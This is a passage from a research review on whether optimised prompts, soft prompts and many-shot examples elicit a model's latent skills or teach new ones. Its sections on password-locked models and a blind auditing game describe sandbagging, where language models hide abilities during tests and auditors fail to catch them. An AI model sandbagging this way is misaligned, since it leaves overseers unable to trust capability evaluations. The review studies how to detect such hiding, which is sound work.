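Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model learns from a set of training examples. Their excess description length adds up the model's loss on each answer just before it trains on that answer, and subtracts the loss the final model would have on equally many new examples:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n L_test(θ*)

Here θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights after i − 1 examples, θ* for the final weights, n for the number of examples, and ℓ for the loss in bits.

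Suppose a model is trained on 100 four-choice questions. While it is guessing, its loss is two bits per answer. If the loss falls to 0.2 bits after ten examples and stays there, on new questions too, the losses add up to 20 + 18 = 38 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits leaves an excess of 18. If the loss falls only after 80 examples, the excess is 164 − 20 = 144 bits. With an excess of 18 bits, the model probably already had the skill and only needed to identify the task, while an excess of 144 bits suggests that it had to learn something substantial.

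Now suppose the answers are random. The model may memorise the entire 200-bit key, but its loss on new questions stays at two bits, so the excess is zero. Excess description length therefore counts only information that helps with new questions and excludes encoded answers, while a prompt's token count doesn't separate the two.

Donoway and colleagues distinguish elicitation from teaching by how the excess per example changes as the training set grows. It falls steadily under elicitation but can rise at first under teaching, because a new skill may become usable only after the model has seen several of its parts. They report that, in companion experiments, teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and reduced the information it needed by a factor of 10 to 100. Quick early gains from learning the expected format can obscure these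 patterns, so they recommend scoring only the answer tokens.

The definition covers only supervised fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Donoway and colleagues don't apply it to prompts, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. A version for prompts made of examples seems easy to construct. One would keep the weights fixed, add the examples to the prompt one at a time, and record the model's loss on each example's answer before adding that example. This wouldn't work for a single instruction or a string from a prompt optimiser, because neither contains a series of answers to score.

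## Control experiments on models known to lack or to have the skill

Researchers can check a prompt search by trying it on models already known to have or lack the skill. If the search gets right answers from a model that can't have the skill, its successes on other models are weak evidence that they have it. Its failures on other models are also weak evidence that they lack the skill if it gets no right answers from a model known to have it.

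A model certainly lacks a skill if its weights are random or if the task involves facts that someone invented after its training. It certainly has the skill if researchers trained it to show that skill only under a specific condition.

### Facts from a network that knows none

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) applied the first kind of control to prompts. The study used LAMA, a test with about 34,000 facts of 41 types, such as birthplaces, employers and capitals. BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, receives a sentence such as "Dante was born in …" and must supply "Florence". With one hand-written sentence pattern for each type of fact, BERT got 31.1% right. LAMA's creators had presented such scores as a lower bound on BERT's factual knowledge, since better wording might produce more correct answers.

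Zhong and colleagues replaced the hand-written words with soft prompts optimised on up to 800 facts of each type, which raised the score to 48.6%. AutoPrompt, an earlier optimiser that searches for ordinary tokens, had reached 42.2%.

Each prompt had to work for every fact of its type, and none of the test facts appeared in the tuning data. Some correct answers could still have come from that data rather than from BERT, because facts of one type share patterns. French was the right answer to 60% of the questions about native languages, and Antarctica to 72% of those about continents. Some names also contain clues, such as the BMW M Coupe in a question about manufacturers. A simple classifier trained only on word counts from the tuning facts answered 24.6% of the test questions correctly, and 62% of those about manufacturers.

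To find out whether prompts exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues ran the same search on a copy of BERT with random weights. The soft prompts still got about 17% right on average across the 41 types, roughly a third of the score with the trained model. Nearly all of these successes came from prompts that made the network give the most common answer. Languages spoken were an exception, with the prompt making the network answer English for some people and French for others. The random network contained no facts, so the prompts must have picked up these answers from the tuning data. Larger and differently trained relatives of BERT gave similar results on a slightly smaller test, scoring 17% to 20% with random weights and 45% to 53% with trained ones.

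AutoPrompt's results on the trained BERT suggest that prompts made of ordinary tokens can carry answers in this way, even though it got 0% from the random network. For six types of fact, AutoPrompt found a prompt that made BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. The one for positions held put "explorers voting municipal → consecrated" after the person's name, and BERT completed it with "bishop" in every case. Readable prompts can have the same effect. Changing "has the position of …" to "has the position of a …" raised the share of people whom BERT called bishops from 9.5% to 50.9%, compared with a true share of 27.3%.

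### Guessable facts and the rest

Some prompts affect a trained network but not a random one, so one can't just subtract the random network's 17% from the 48.6%. Zhong and colleagues instead divided the facts into easy and hard. They called a fact easy if at least one of three predictors fitted to the tuning data got it right: the word-counting classifier, a copy of BERT fine-tuned after they randomised all its weights, or a copy fine-tuned after they randomised only its token vectors. The table gives the percentage of each group that the trained BERT got right, averaged over the types of fact.

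| Prompt | All facts | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Mined or paraphrased sentences | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Soft prompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Soft prompts scored 34 points higher than the hand-written patterns on the easy facts and 9 points higher on the hard ones. Allowing for the number of facts in each group, roughly two thirds of the improvement came from facts that could be guessed from the tuning data. For AutoPrompt, the share was over four fifths.

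The 9 points on hard facts are the best evidence that optimised prompts also brought out knowledge that the hand-written ones had missed. Simple rewording was enough to bring out some of it. The hand-written prompt for citizenship was "X is … citizen", and BERT got none of these questions right, evidently because it supplied adjectives such as "Danish" when the correct answer was the name of a country. The paraphrase "X is a citizen of …" raised the score to 41.5% overall and 31.9% on the hard facts. A five-word English pattern can't contain the nationalities of hundreds of people, so the new prompt clearly elicited knowledge that BERT already had.

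Guessing is useless on the two questions about capitals, because almost every country or region has a different capital. On these questions, soft prompts did worse than the hand-written patterns (59.6% against 68.0%). That fits the view that much of the gain elsewhere came from guessing, though Zhong and colleagues suspect that good prompts for capitals are rare and hard for the search to find.

A cleverer predictor might guess some of the hard facts from the tuning data, as Zhong and colleagues point out. BERT may also have known many of the easy ones, since it got 41.5% of them right with the hand-written patterns. The split sorts facts by whether someone could have guessed them, so it can't show how BERT arrived at a particular answer. Some mistakes reveal more about that, such as BERT placing Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica with either kind of optimised prompt.

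Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, also optimised soft prompts for factual questions and concluded from the large gains that earlier work had underestimated the models' knowledge. The results on the hard facts support that conclusion, but the underestimate was smaller than the full gain suggests. Later researchers tried to remove the incentive to guess. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of factual-knowledge tests, describes a test in which all answers are equally common and a method that makes every answer equally probable when the prompt names no person or thing.

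### Labels that no model could know

The idea of such controls comes from work on probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a language model's internal vectors, for example to tell nouns from verbs. If a probe succeeds, the vectors may have contained that distinction, or the probe may have learned it from its own training examples.

To separate these, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 grammatical labels at random. A word kept its label in every sentence. The model can't have known these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang then calculated

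selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted inputs, scored 97.2% on real grammar labels and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did equally well on grammar, but the neural network's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the network did almost as well on random labels.

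*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so memorising is the best strategy. The paper instead proposes controls that remove information from the model's vectors, and Zhong and colleagues based their random network on that proposal. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures description length rather than accuracy, which avoids having to adjust the probe until its selectivity looks right.

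The choice between random weights and random labels matters a great deal for prompts. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tried both in *Probing via Prompting*, using prefix-tuning with a 200-token prefix on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The table shows the percentage of labels predicted correctly.

| Task | Trained GPT-2 | GPT-2 with random weights | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
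| Real grammatical labels | 94.3 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| Random labels | 74.5 | 7.7 | 6.6 |

With random weights, the prefix did little better than always giving the most common label. Results were similar on four other language tasks, and Li and colleagues took this as a sign that prefixes learn little by themselves and mainly extract what training has put into the model. Yet the same method got the trained GPT-2 to produce 74.5% of the random labels, which it can't have learned in training. Li and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that a prefix can steer a trained network's internal vectors, while noise in a random network interferes.

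A random network lacks the skill in question, but it also can't reliably tell words apart or use what a prompt contains, so it is a poor stand-in for a trained model that merely doesn't know the answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a random network failed almost completely on grade-school word problems, but for the same reason, this result can't show how much a prompt could teach a trained model. A stricter test keeps the trained model and changes the right answers. In such a test with GPT-2, the prefix in effect gave the model a dictionary of made-up labels. Greenblatt and Roger use a similar case to explain which prompts don't count as evidence of an ability. Asking a model to translate like a professional tests its French, whereas putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt supplies the vocabulary.

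### Invented facts in larger models

The same problem appears in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied a way to check unlearning, in which developers try to remove private or dangerous information from a model without retraining it from scratch. An auditor searches for a soft prompt that brings the information back, and may conclude from a success that the model still contained it.

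Chen and colleagues tested this conclusion with questions about invented authors. They compared the original Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with copies they had trained on the invented facts, and with trained copies that had then gone through one of seven unlearning methods. For each question, they added soft tokens and adjusted them until the model gave the right answer, doubling the number of tokens whenever the search failed.

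Llama 2 is older than the invented authors, so it can't have read about them. The original model needed 3.07 soft tokens on average to produce an answer, the copy that had learned the facts needed 2.95, and the copies after unlearning needed between 3.06 and 3.40. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of the models. Results for Llama 3 were similar, but it is a less certain control because it came out after the authors were invented. When the search ran longer, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer.

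An auditor who applied this method to the original Llama 2 would have concluded that the model knew everything about invented people. The search makes a new prompt for each known answer, so the prompt's vectors can encode that answer. The search also found prompts that produced meaningless text, and a single soft token made a model output 150 random characters.

Prompts made of ordinary tokens might do better in this role because they are weaker. Schwarzschild and colleagues, for example, found short prompts for facts that a model had supposedly forgotten, but not for random strings. Chen and colleagues consider such prompts promising for audits but didn't test them.

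### Skills behind a password

Checking for missed skills requires a model that has an ability but doesn't show it. Researchers know of few natural cases, so Greenblatt and Roger created artificial ones, which they call password-locked models. They trained a model on answers from a strong model when the prompt contained a certain password, and on answers from a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong. The trained model wrote good code or solved mathematics problems when given the password, and performed poorly without it.

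The password contains nothing about the problem, so the score with it is a fair measure of the model's own ability. A tester who doesn't know the password can try other ways of bringing the ability out, and the natural measure of success is

recovery = (score with the tester's method − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked and 60% with the password, a prompt that raises the locked score to 30% recovers a quarter of the hidden ability.

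Greenblatt and Roger mostly tested fine-tuning. When answers were long, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Prompting was less reliable. On the multiple-choice test, they trained the model to keep performing poorly even after a correctly solved example, and they note that a few examples in the prompt are sometimes not enough. But they say their models are poorly suited to evaluating prompting, because they made no special effort to build locks that resist it.

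Researchers have since tried to build stronger locks. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds a second round of training to an ordinary password lock so that the model's internal representations also change when the password is missing, on the assumption that this makes the ability harder to bring out. The paper also reports that supplying the start of a locked model's reply recovers part of the hidden ability, without solved examples or training.

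In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), a wrong password restored the abilities of three locked models as fully as the right one did, and part of a password restored some of them. The experiment supplied the password as stored internal data rather than as text, so it doesn't show that typing a wrong password would work. But it suggests that planted skills may be easier to bring out than skills hidden for other reasons. Greenblatt and Roger raise the same concern. In a toy task, models they had locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models they had locked afterwards.

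### A blind test

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which models had the skill. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models and another team examine them without knowing which had a hidden ability. (Sandbagging means hiding one's true ability in a test.) Two models had a hidden ability that a password could reveal, and the other three had none. The second team had 160 working hours and could read the models' answers, inspect their internal activity and try any prompt.

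The team judged only one of the five models correctly. It identified one of the two models with a hidden ability, where prompting had recovered part of that ability, but declared the other safe. It also suspected all three harmless models. The team based most of these judgements on prompts. It tried solved examples and 16 general instructions, including some that it didn't expect to help a harmless model, such as Bible verses. It reasoned that a large improvement would suggest a hidden ability. But many prompts improved the harmless models just as much, and the model it missed improved less than one of the harmless ones.

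Different harmless models also responded to different prompts, so comparing each one with a model known to be honest didn't help the team. Taylor and colleagues add that the rules rewarded confident accusations, which probably made the team sound surer than it was. In an earlier, easier round, the team accused no harmless models.

When the team could also fine-tune the models, it judged two of the five correctly. Training on one correct solution brought out the full hidden ability in both locked models, though the team ran out of time before trying it on the relevant task for one of them. Fine-tuning could also raise a score by more than the password did. On a set of computer security puzzles, one model gained 13 points from the password but about 35 from training on a single solution. In noughts and crosses, training on one game took most models close to a perfect score, because the opponent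 always played the same way and a model could repeat the moves. Training had encoded the answer, but anyone who saw only the scores could mistake it for a hidden skill.

### The two error rates

A prompt search can therefore go wrong in two ways. Let f be the probability that it succeeds on a model without the skill, and m the probability that it fails on a model with it. By Bayes' rule, a success changes the odds that the model has the skill as follows:

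odds after a success = odds before × (1 − m) / f

A failed search multiplies the odds that a model has the skill by m / (1 − f), where m is the share of models with the skill on which the search fails, and f is the share of models without it on which the search succeeds. Suppose a search succeeds on 30% of models that lack a skill and fails on 40% of models that have it. A success then doubles the odds, since 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. A failure multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.7, which cuts them to about 57% of what they were.

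For the soft prompts of Chen and colleagues, f was 1 and m was 0, so the factor for a success is 1 and the auditor learns nothing from it. In the first round of the blind test, the team suspected all three harmless models and one of the two with a hidden ability, which gives a factor of 0.5. Taken literally, this means the team's suspicion made it less likely that a model had a hidden ability. Five models are far too few to estimate a rate, but the results give no sign that the method worked.

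No single value of f or m holds for all prompting. How easily someone could guess the answers and how well the model can read what the prompt contains both affect f, while m depends on how the skill is hidden. A more powerful search tends to reduce m and increase f. On the hard facts in LAMA, AutoPrompt scored only 2 points higher than the hand-written patterns, while soft prompts scored 9 points higher, so AutoPrompt probably missed knowledge that BERT had. But the soft prompts also drew "facts" from a random network, and AutoPrompt drew none from it.

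For a particular model, the rate of false successes is easier to measure than the rate of misses, because a tester can run the same search on that model with wrong answers as the target. Measuring misses requires a planted skill, and the measured rate may be too low if planted skills are easier to find than natural ones.

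## Testing discovered prompts on new problems and new models

Control experiments need a model whose skills the tester already knows. A simpler check is to fix the prompt and score it on held-out problems. Experimenters usually divide their problems into three sets. The optimiser uses the training problems and their answers to write prompts, validation scores determine which prompt to keep, and the test problems are used only to score that prompt. Skipping this separation can change the result a great deal. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports 95.3% accuracy in a diagnostic run where the optimiser received the test questions as feedback, compared with 73.4% when those questions were withheld.

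A prompt that contains only the answers to the training problems shouldn't help on the test problems. A good test score therefore rules out such a prompt, provided that the training answers don't also answer any of the test problems. A random split of the three-digit products would often put 628 × 347 in one set and 347 × 628 in the other, though both have the same answer.

However, a good test score doesn't show that the skill was latent. The prompt may have taught the model a method, or the old and new problems may share a pattern that lets the model answer without the skill. For example, Zhong and colleagues' soft prompts made a network with random weights give the most common answer.

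### How many problems rule out luck

A prompt can also do well on a set of problems by chance, and an optimiser that tries many prompts will tend to pick the lucky ones. Suppose a prompt gives the right answer to a share a of all problems of some kind, and we try it on N of them, drawn at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that its score exceeds a by ε or more is at most

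exp(−2Nε²)

With 100 problems and ε = 0.2, this is about 0.0003. The formula assumes that nobody used these problems to choose the prompt. An optimiser does use them, so we need a limit that holds for every prompt it could have chosen. If there are M possible prompts, the chance that at least one of them is this lucky is at most M times as large. Setting M exp(−2Nε²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

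ε = √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2N )

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, no prompt's score on the N problems exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε. If M is the number of possible prompts of k tokens from a vocabulary of V, then ln M = k ln V. With ten tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.75 for 100 problems, 0.24 for 1,000 and 0.07 for 10,000. A held-out test involves only one prompt, so M = 1 and ε is 0.12 for 100 problems.

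Yu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, with larger constants. Their formula requires about 94,000 problems to guarantee that a ten-token prompt's score is within ten percentage points of its true accuracy, while the simple count requires about 5,600. In both, the number of problems required grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length.

Their more interesting result is a converse. They design a transformer and a collection of problems for which nearly every random sample of N problems has a prompt that is in effect an answer key, allowing the transformer to solve the whole sample and almost nothing else. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 47-token prompts are long enough to do this for 95% of samples of 100 problems, with scores on the sample at least 95 points above the true accuracy. Yu and colleagues conclude that having enough problems for the prompt's length is necessary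 and sufficient, but it is necessary only in the worst case. A trained model may be unable to use such prompts, in which case fewer problems would be enough.

In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared such bounds with real test errors using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. Given a text prompt for each class, CLIP classifies an image by picking the class whose prompt matches it best. Their search built these prompts one token at a time, trying all 49,408 tokens in the vocabulary at each step. The table gives errors in per cent.

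| Image collection | Prompts | Error on tuning images | Error on new images | Bound from counting prompts | Bound using a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Searched | 2.3 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Searched | 14.2 | 18.0 | 47.1 | 26.6 |
| OfficeHome | Searched | 7.0 | 11.5 | 60.1 | 26.0 |
| ImageNet | Handwritten | 24.3 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 31.9 |

The last column, with minor adjustments, replaces ln M with −ln P(p), where P(p) is the probability a language model gives to the prompt p. More likely prompts have a shorter description length and therefore get a tighter guarantee.

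Akinwande and colleagues also replaced some of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. Accuracy then fell on both the tuning images and new images, so the search could not make prompts of five tokens per class memorise the false labels. This is reassuring about short hard prompts, but not about soft prompts, which can hold far more information. The bounds also assume that CLIP never trained on the tuning images and that some prompt works well, which Akinwande and colleagues attribute largely to what CLIP learned in training.

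The guarantees are weak when there is little data. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech and tuned the prompt on at most 160 comments. An optimiser that aimed only for accuracy produced a long question listing grounds for prejudice, such as race and religion, which had an error of 8.7% on the tuning comments and 14.1% on new ones. An optimiser that also favoured likely prompts produced "Is this hate speech?", with errors of 13.1% and 11.2%. The longer prompt had overfitted the tuning comments. The guarantee for the short prompt was an error of at most 46.8%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so in practice one still needs a separate test set.

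### New problems of the same kind

Papers on several prompt optimisers now report tuning and test scores separately. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser that works in plain language. A language model reads transcripts of attempts at a few training problems, along with the scores and any error messages, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same problems, the program scores it on the validation set. The program then chooses prompts to rewrite next from those with the best score so far on at least one validation problem, so it keeps developing several different approaches.

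With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average test score on six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2. The largest gain, from 38.0 to 69.0, was on HotpotQA, where answering questions requires facts from several documents. The starting prompt for one step of this task contained only an instruction to produce a query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version adds that a first search has already taken place, that the new query must find what the first one missed, and that rephrasing the question won't help. A person given only the starting prompt couldn't have known this and would probably have done badly too. Much of the gain may therefore come from explaining the task to the model, which is neither an encoded answer nor good evidence of a hidden skill.

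Discovered prompts usually improve accuracy less on test problems than on validation problems. Mitra and Mahmud used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for two smaller models on five benchmarks. In the 17 runs that changed the prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation problems and 5.2 on the test problems. Test accuracy fell in three of the 12 runs where validation accuracy improved.

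In one task, GPT-4.1 Mini had to decide whether a statement is hearsay under US law, using a six-step procedure written by GPT-5. The procedure raised validation accuracy from 76% to 96%, but correct test answers rose only from 35 to 36 out of 49, because it corrected seven answers and made six others wrong. Even a larger gain would have been hard to attribute to GPT-4.1 Mini, since the legal reasoning in the prompt came from a stronger model.

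The hearsay optimiser could see the validation questions from the second round on, so it might have copied them into the prompt. Its instructions forbade even disguised copying, such as reusing a story with the names changed. Mitra and Mahmud also searched the final prompts for any eight consecutive words from the benchmarks, though this search can't detect paraphrases. They found no matches in 16 of 19 prompts, and only a stock mathematical phrase or an answer template in the other three.

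A prompt's score can drop from validation to test even if nothing in the prompt was copied from the validation tasks, because the best of several noisy scores is probably too high. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) explains its own drop this way. Its optimiser chose prompts on only 24 validation tasks, yet the winner raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 new tasks that shared no topic with those the optimiser had seen. But in one run in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a gain of 15.6 points during selection became a loss of 3.2 points on new HotpotQA questions.

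Withholding examples from the optimiser is not a good remedy, because it loses most of the gain on test problems. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) reports an average test gain of 8.0 points when the optimiser saw only problems the model had failed, and 1.4 points when it saw no examples. The failed problems evidently contained information that also helped with other problems.

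Many test sets are too small to measure a prompt's effect reliably. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 49.3% to 59.3%, while Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser lowered it from 53.3% to 50.0%. One problem is worth 3.3 points, and even for one fixed prompt, the formula above allows for an error of up to 22 points.

### From chess puzzles to chess games

A prompt that improves results on new problems from the same source may not help on other tasks. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on eight models, using 559 chess puzzles for tuning and another 559 for testing, and then tested prompts on a related task. Four models improved significantly on the new puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved the most, from 26.3% to 33.9%, with prompts that averaged only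 930 characters and consisted mostly of examples.

They then had three of the improved models each play up to ten moves from ten starting positions against Stockfish, a strong chess program. For each move, they measured how much worse it was than Stockfish's choice. The average loss per move did not fall significantly for any of the three.

This could be because every puzzle has a single best move, often the start of a forced win, so advice to look first at checks and captures suits puzzles. Many positions in a game offer no such win. The gains were largest on short puzzles and on those with a checkmate in two moves, which fits this explanation.

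But the evidence against transfer to real games is weak. With its original prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro had an average loss of 4,608 hundredths of a pawn per move but a median of only 47, so a few disastrous moves account for most of the average and could hide a real improvement. With the new prompts, DeepSeek V4 Pro lost by checkmate in 6 of 30 games, down from 9, and Qwen3.8 27B in 9, down from 14.

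### The same prompt on another model

Researchers can also test a prompt on the same problems with a different model. If a prompt works by exploiting a peculiarity of one network, as an optimised string of gibberish might, it should fail on others. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) makes this argument for models that read images. Prompts tuned on three other models scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher on the target model than a prompt that a rival optimiser had tuned on that model.

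Success on a second model makes such peculiarities a less likely explanation, but the prompt could still be either drawing on a latent skill or teaching a new one. A request to work in steps can help any model that can multiply, and an explanation of long multiplication can help any model that can follow it. A prompt that openly contains the answer may transfer best of all, because almost any model can repeat 217,916 on request.

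The pattern of transfer across tasks gives some further evidence. Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts on Qwen3-8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. Qwen3-8B also rewrote the prompts, so their advice did not come from a stronger model. The table shows GPT-4.1 Mini's test scores.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | Prompt tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini | Prompt tuned on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 38.0 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
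| HoVer (checking claims) | 46.3 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA (hiding private details) | 78.6 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 47.8 | 52.7 | 49.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 49.3 | 59.3 | 52.7 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 58.2 | 64.1 | 59.3 |

The Qwen prompts raised scores by 9.0 points on average, and HotpotQA alone accounts for half of that gain. Most of the benefit carried over on the first three tasks, where the prompt can describe the model's particular job in a larger system. Much less carried over in mathematics, where the starting prompt already made the task clear. This suggests that the part that transferred was largely information about the task contained in the prompt.

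Transfer is less reliable in other studies. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tried prompts tuned for each of 11 models on the other models. The task was to judge whether a statement follows from a text, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped two other models, but less than they helped DeepSeek-V3. Both that paper and *APO-DD* (2026) report cases where a tuned prompt did worse than the original prompt when used on another model.

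Lesort and colleagues' chess prompts raised accuracy in 31 of 49 pairings with a model other than the one they were tuned on, and lowered it in 16. The prompt tuned on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the model that had gained most from tuning, made five of the seven other models worse. The only prompt that helped all seven was tuned on Jev 1.13, which simply picks one of the legal moves and had solved just 7% of the puzzles before tuning. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than the prompts tuned on DeepSeek did. Jev's own skill is unlikely to explain this. The prompt may contain a stronger player's advice, because the optimisers that write instructions in this study use Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solves 55% of the puzzles.

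*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the examples in prompts as far as possible while keeping each prompt effective for a given model. The shortened prompt for Gemma-2-9B worked on all five other models, with an average accuracy of 96.7%, while the one for Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none. Prompts that kept more information tended to transfer better. A bare cue may work only because of associations in one model's weights, whereas a fuller prompt supplies more of what any model would need. A failure to transfer can therefore be consistent with latent skill in the first model, but it may also occur because the second model lacks the skill or already does what the prompt asks.

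### Who solves the Game of 24?

In the Game of 24, the player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested frozen models on 100 of these puzzles in sequence. With each puzzle, the model also received a written memory, which the same model edited between puzzles, keeping whatever seemed useful. It never saw the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

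| What the model received | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10 | 12 |
| Instructions that encourage Python code, empty memory | 19 | 10 |
| The same instructions and similar earlier puzzles with the model's answers | 6 | 11 |
| The same instructions and the edited memory | 93 | 14 |
| The same instructions and a memory edited with the help of similar earlier puzzles | 99 | 14 |

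Early in the sequence, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that solves the game by brute force and stored it in the memory. Four numbers allow at most 24 orders, 64 choices of operations and five ways to place brackets, or 7,680 expressions, which a computer can check in an instant. For each later puzzle, GPT-4o copied out roughly the same program, and a Python interpreter ran it.

The stored program passes the test on new problems because GPT-4o wrote it before seeing the later puzzles. The prompt supplies a complete method for each of those puzzles, which looks like teaching, but GPT-4o wrote the program itself, so the sequence as a whole looks more like elicitation. The researchers contributed the encouragement to use code, the interpreter and the memory. With only the encouragement and the interpreter, GPT-4o reached just 19%, so the memory mainly made it use a good method every time.

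This brought out GPT-4o's skill at programming. We can apply Aaronson's idea of removing the supposed computer to see what is lost. Without GPT-4o, anyone could still get the solution by typing the four numbers into the stored program, but without the interpreter, GPT-4o would have to work through thousands of expressions in writing. The 99% therefore measures the model, program and interpreter together. The 10% on the plain request is a better guide to how well GPT-4o finds solutions by its own arithmetic, at least with that wording.

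Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept calculating by hand in the Game of 24, but its 14% score doesn't show that it was unable to write such a program. In another test, where the task was to insert the missing operators into equations, Claude found and stored a program, and its score rose from 44.8% to 100%. GPT-4o's stored program would probably have helped Claude in the Game of 24, but we couldn't tell from that whether the program had taught Claude a method or reminded it of one. Suzgun and colleagues tried passing memories from larger models to smaller ones, with mixed results, and concluded that a memory can't fully make up for a weak model.

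In an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, the missing knowledge clearly came from outside the model. GPT-4o had to write code for a recently introduced AMD processor, and its programs used only 4.25% of the processor's vector capacity on average, even after up to ten rounds of correction. GEPA looked up passages in technical manuals that matched the error messages and added their advice to the prompt. A single prompt made this way raised the average to 26.85%. This is probably teaching, but GEPA had tuned the prompt on the same programming tasks used to score it. Agrawal and colleagues did this deliberately because they wanted good programs, not a measurement of skill. The score therefore doesn't measure how much of the improvement would carry over to new programs for the same processor.

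## Experiments with long prompts full of examples

Prompt optimisers turn solved problems into advice, but a prompt can also contain the solved problems themselves, followed by a new one. GPT-3 made this kind of in-context learning well known in 2020, although its context window of 2,048 tokens could hold only a few examples. By 2024, as *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) notes, GPT-4o could accept 128,000 tokens. Google's Gemini 1.5 models could accept a million, enough for a small training set or a whole book.

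Researchers have explained the benefit of examples in two ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that a few examples activate the right part of the knowledge already stored in the weights, which would be elicitation. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes a view, dating back to the GPT-3 paper, that learning has an outer and an inner loop. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a wide range of tasks. In the inner loop, the trained model adapts to the examples in its prompt, which would make the prompt a form of teaching.

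### From a handful of examples to thousands

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* by Agarwal and colleagues (2024), an early systematic study of very long prompts, found that models did substantially better on various tasks with hundreds or even thousands of examples than with a few. According to *AdapShot* (2026), the study also tested two variants that depend less on human-labelled data. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) cites Agarwal and colleagues' study as one that sometimes got its best result with fewer than the maximum number of examples.

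Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested prompts with images and up to almost 2,000 examples. These prompts did substantially better than prompts with fewer than 100 examples on every data set. On many of the data sets, Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, so each doubling added about the same amount.

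Researchers often pick the examples for long prompts at random and use the same set for every question, so nobody has fitted the prompt to the test answers.

Later studies found less uniform gains. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) tested models on data from tables, with solved examples in the prompt. Going from 8 to 512 examples improved accuracy by only about 1.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 4.7% for GPT-5-mini. A model with extra training on such prompts improved by over 15%. How much a model gains from examples therefore depends on another skill in its weights, learning from a prompt.

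*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used examples that include the reasoning as well as the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 16 to 128 examples. The third test consists of questions about detective stories.

| Test | Model | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
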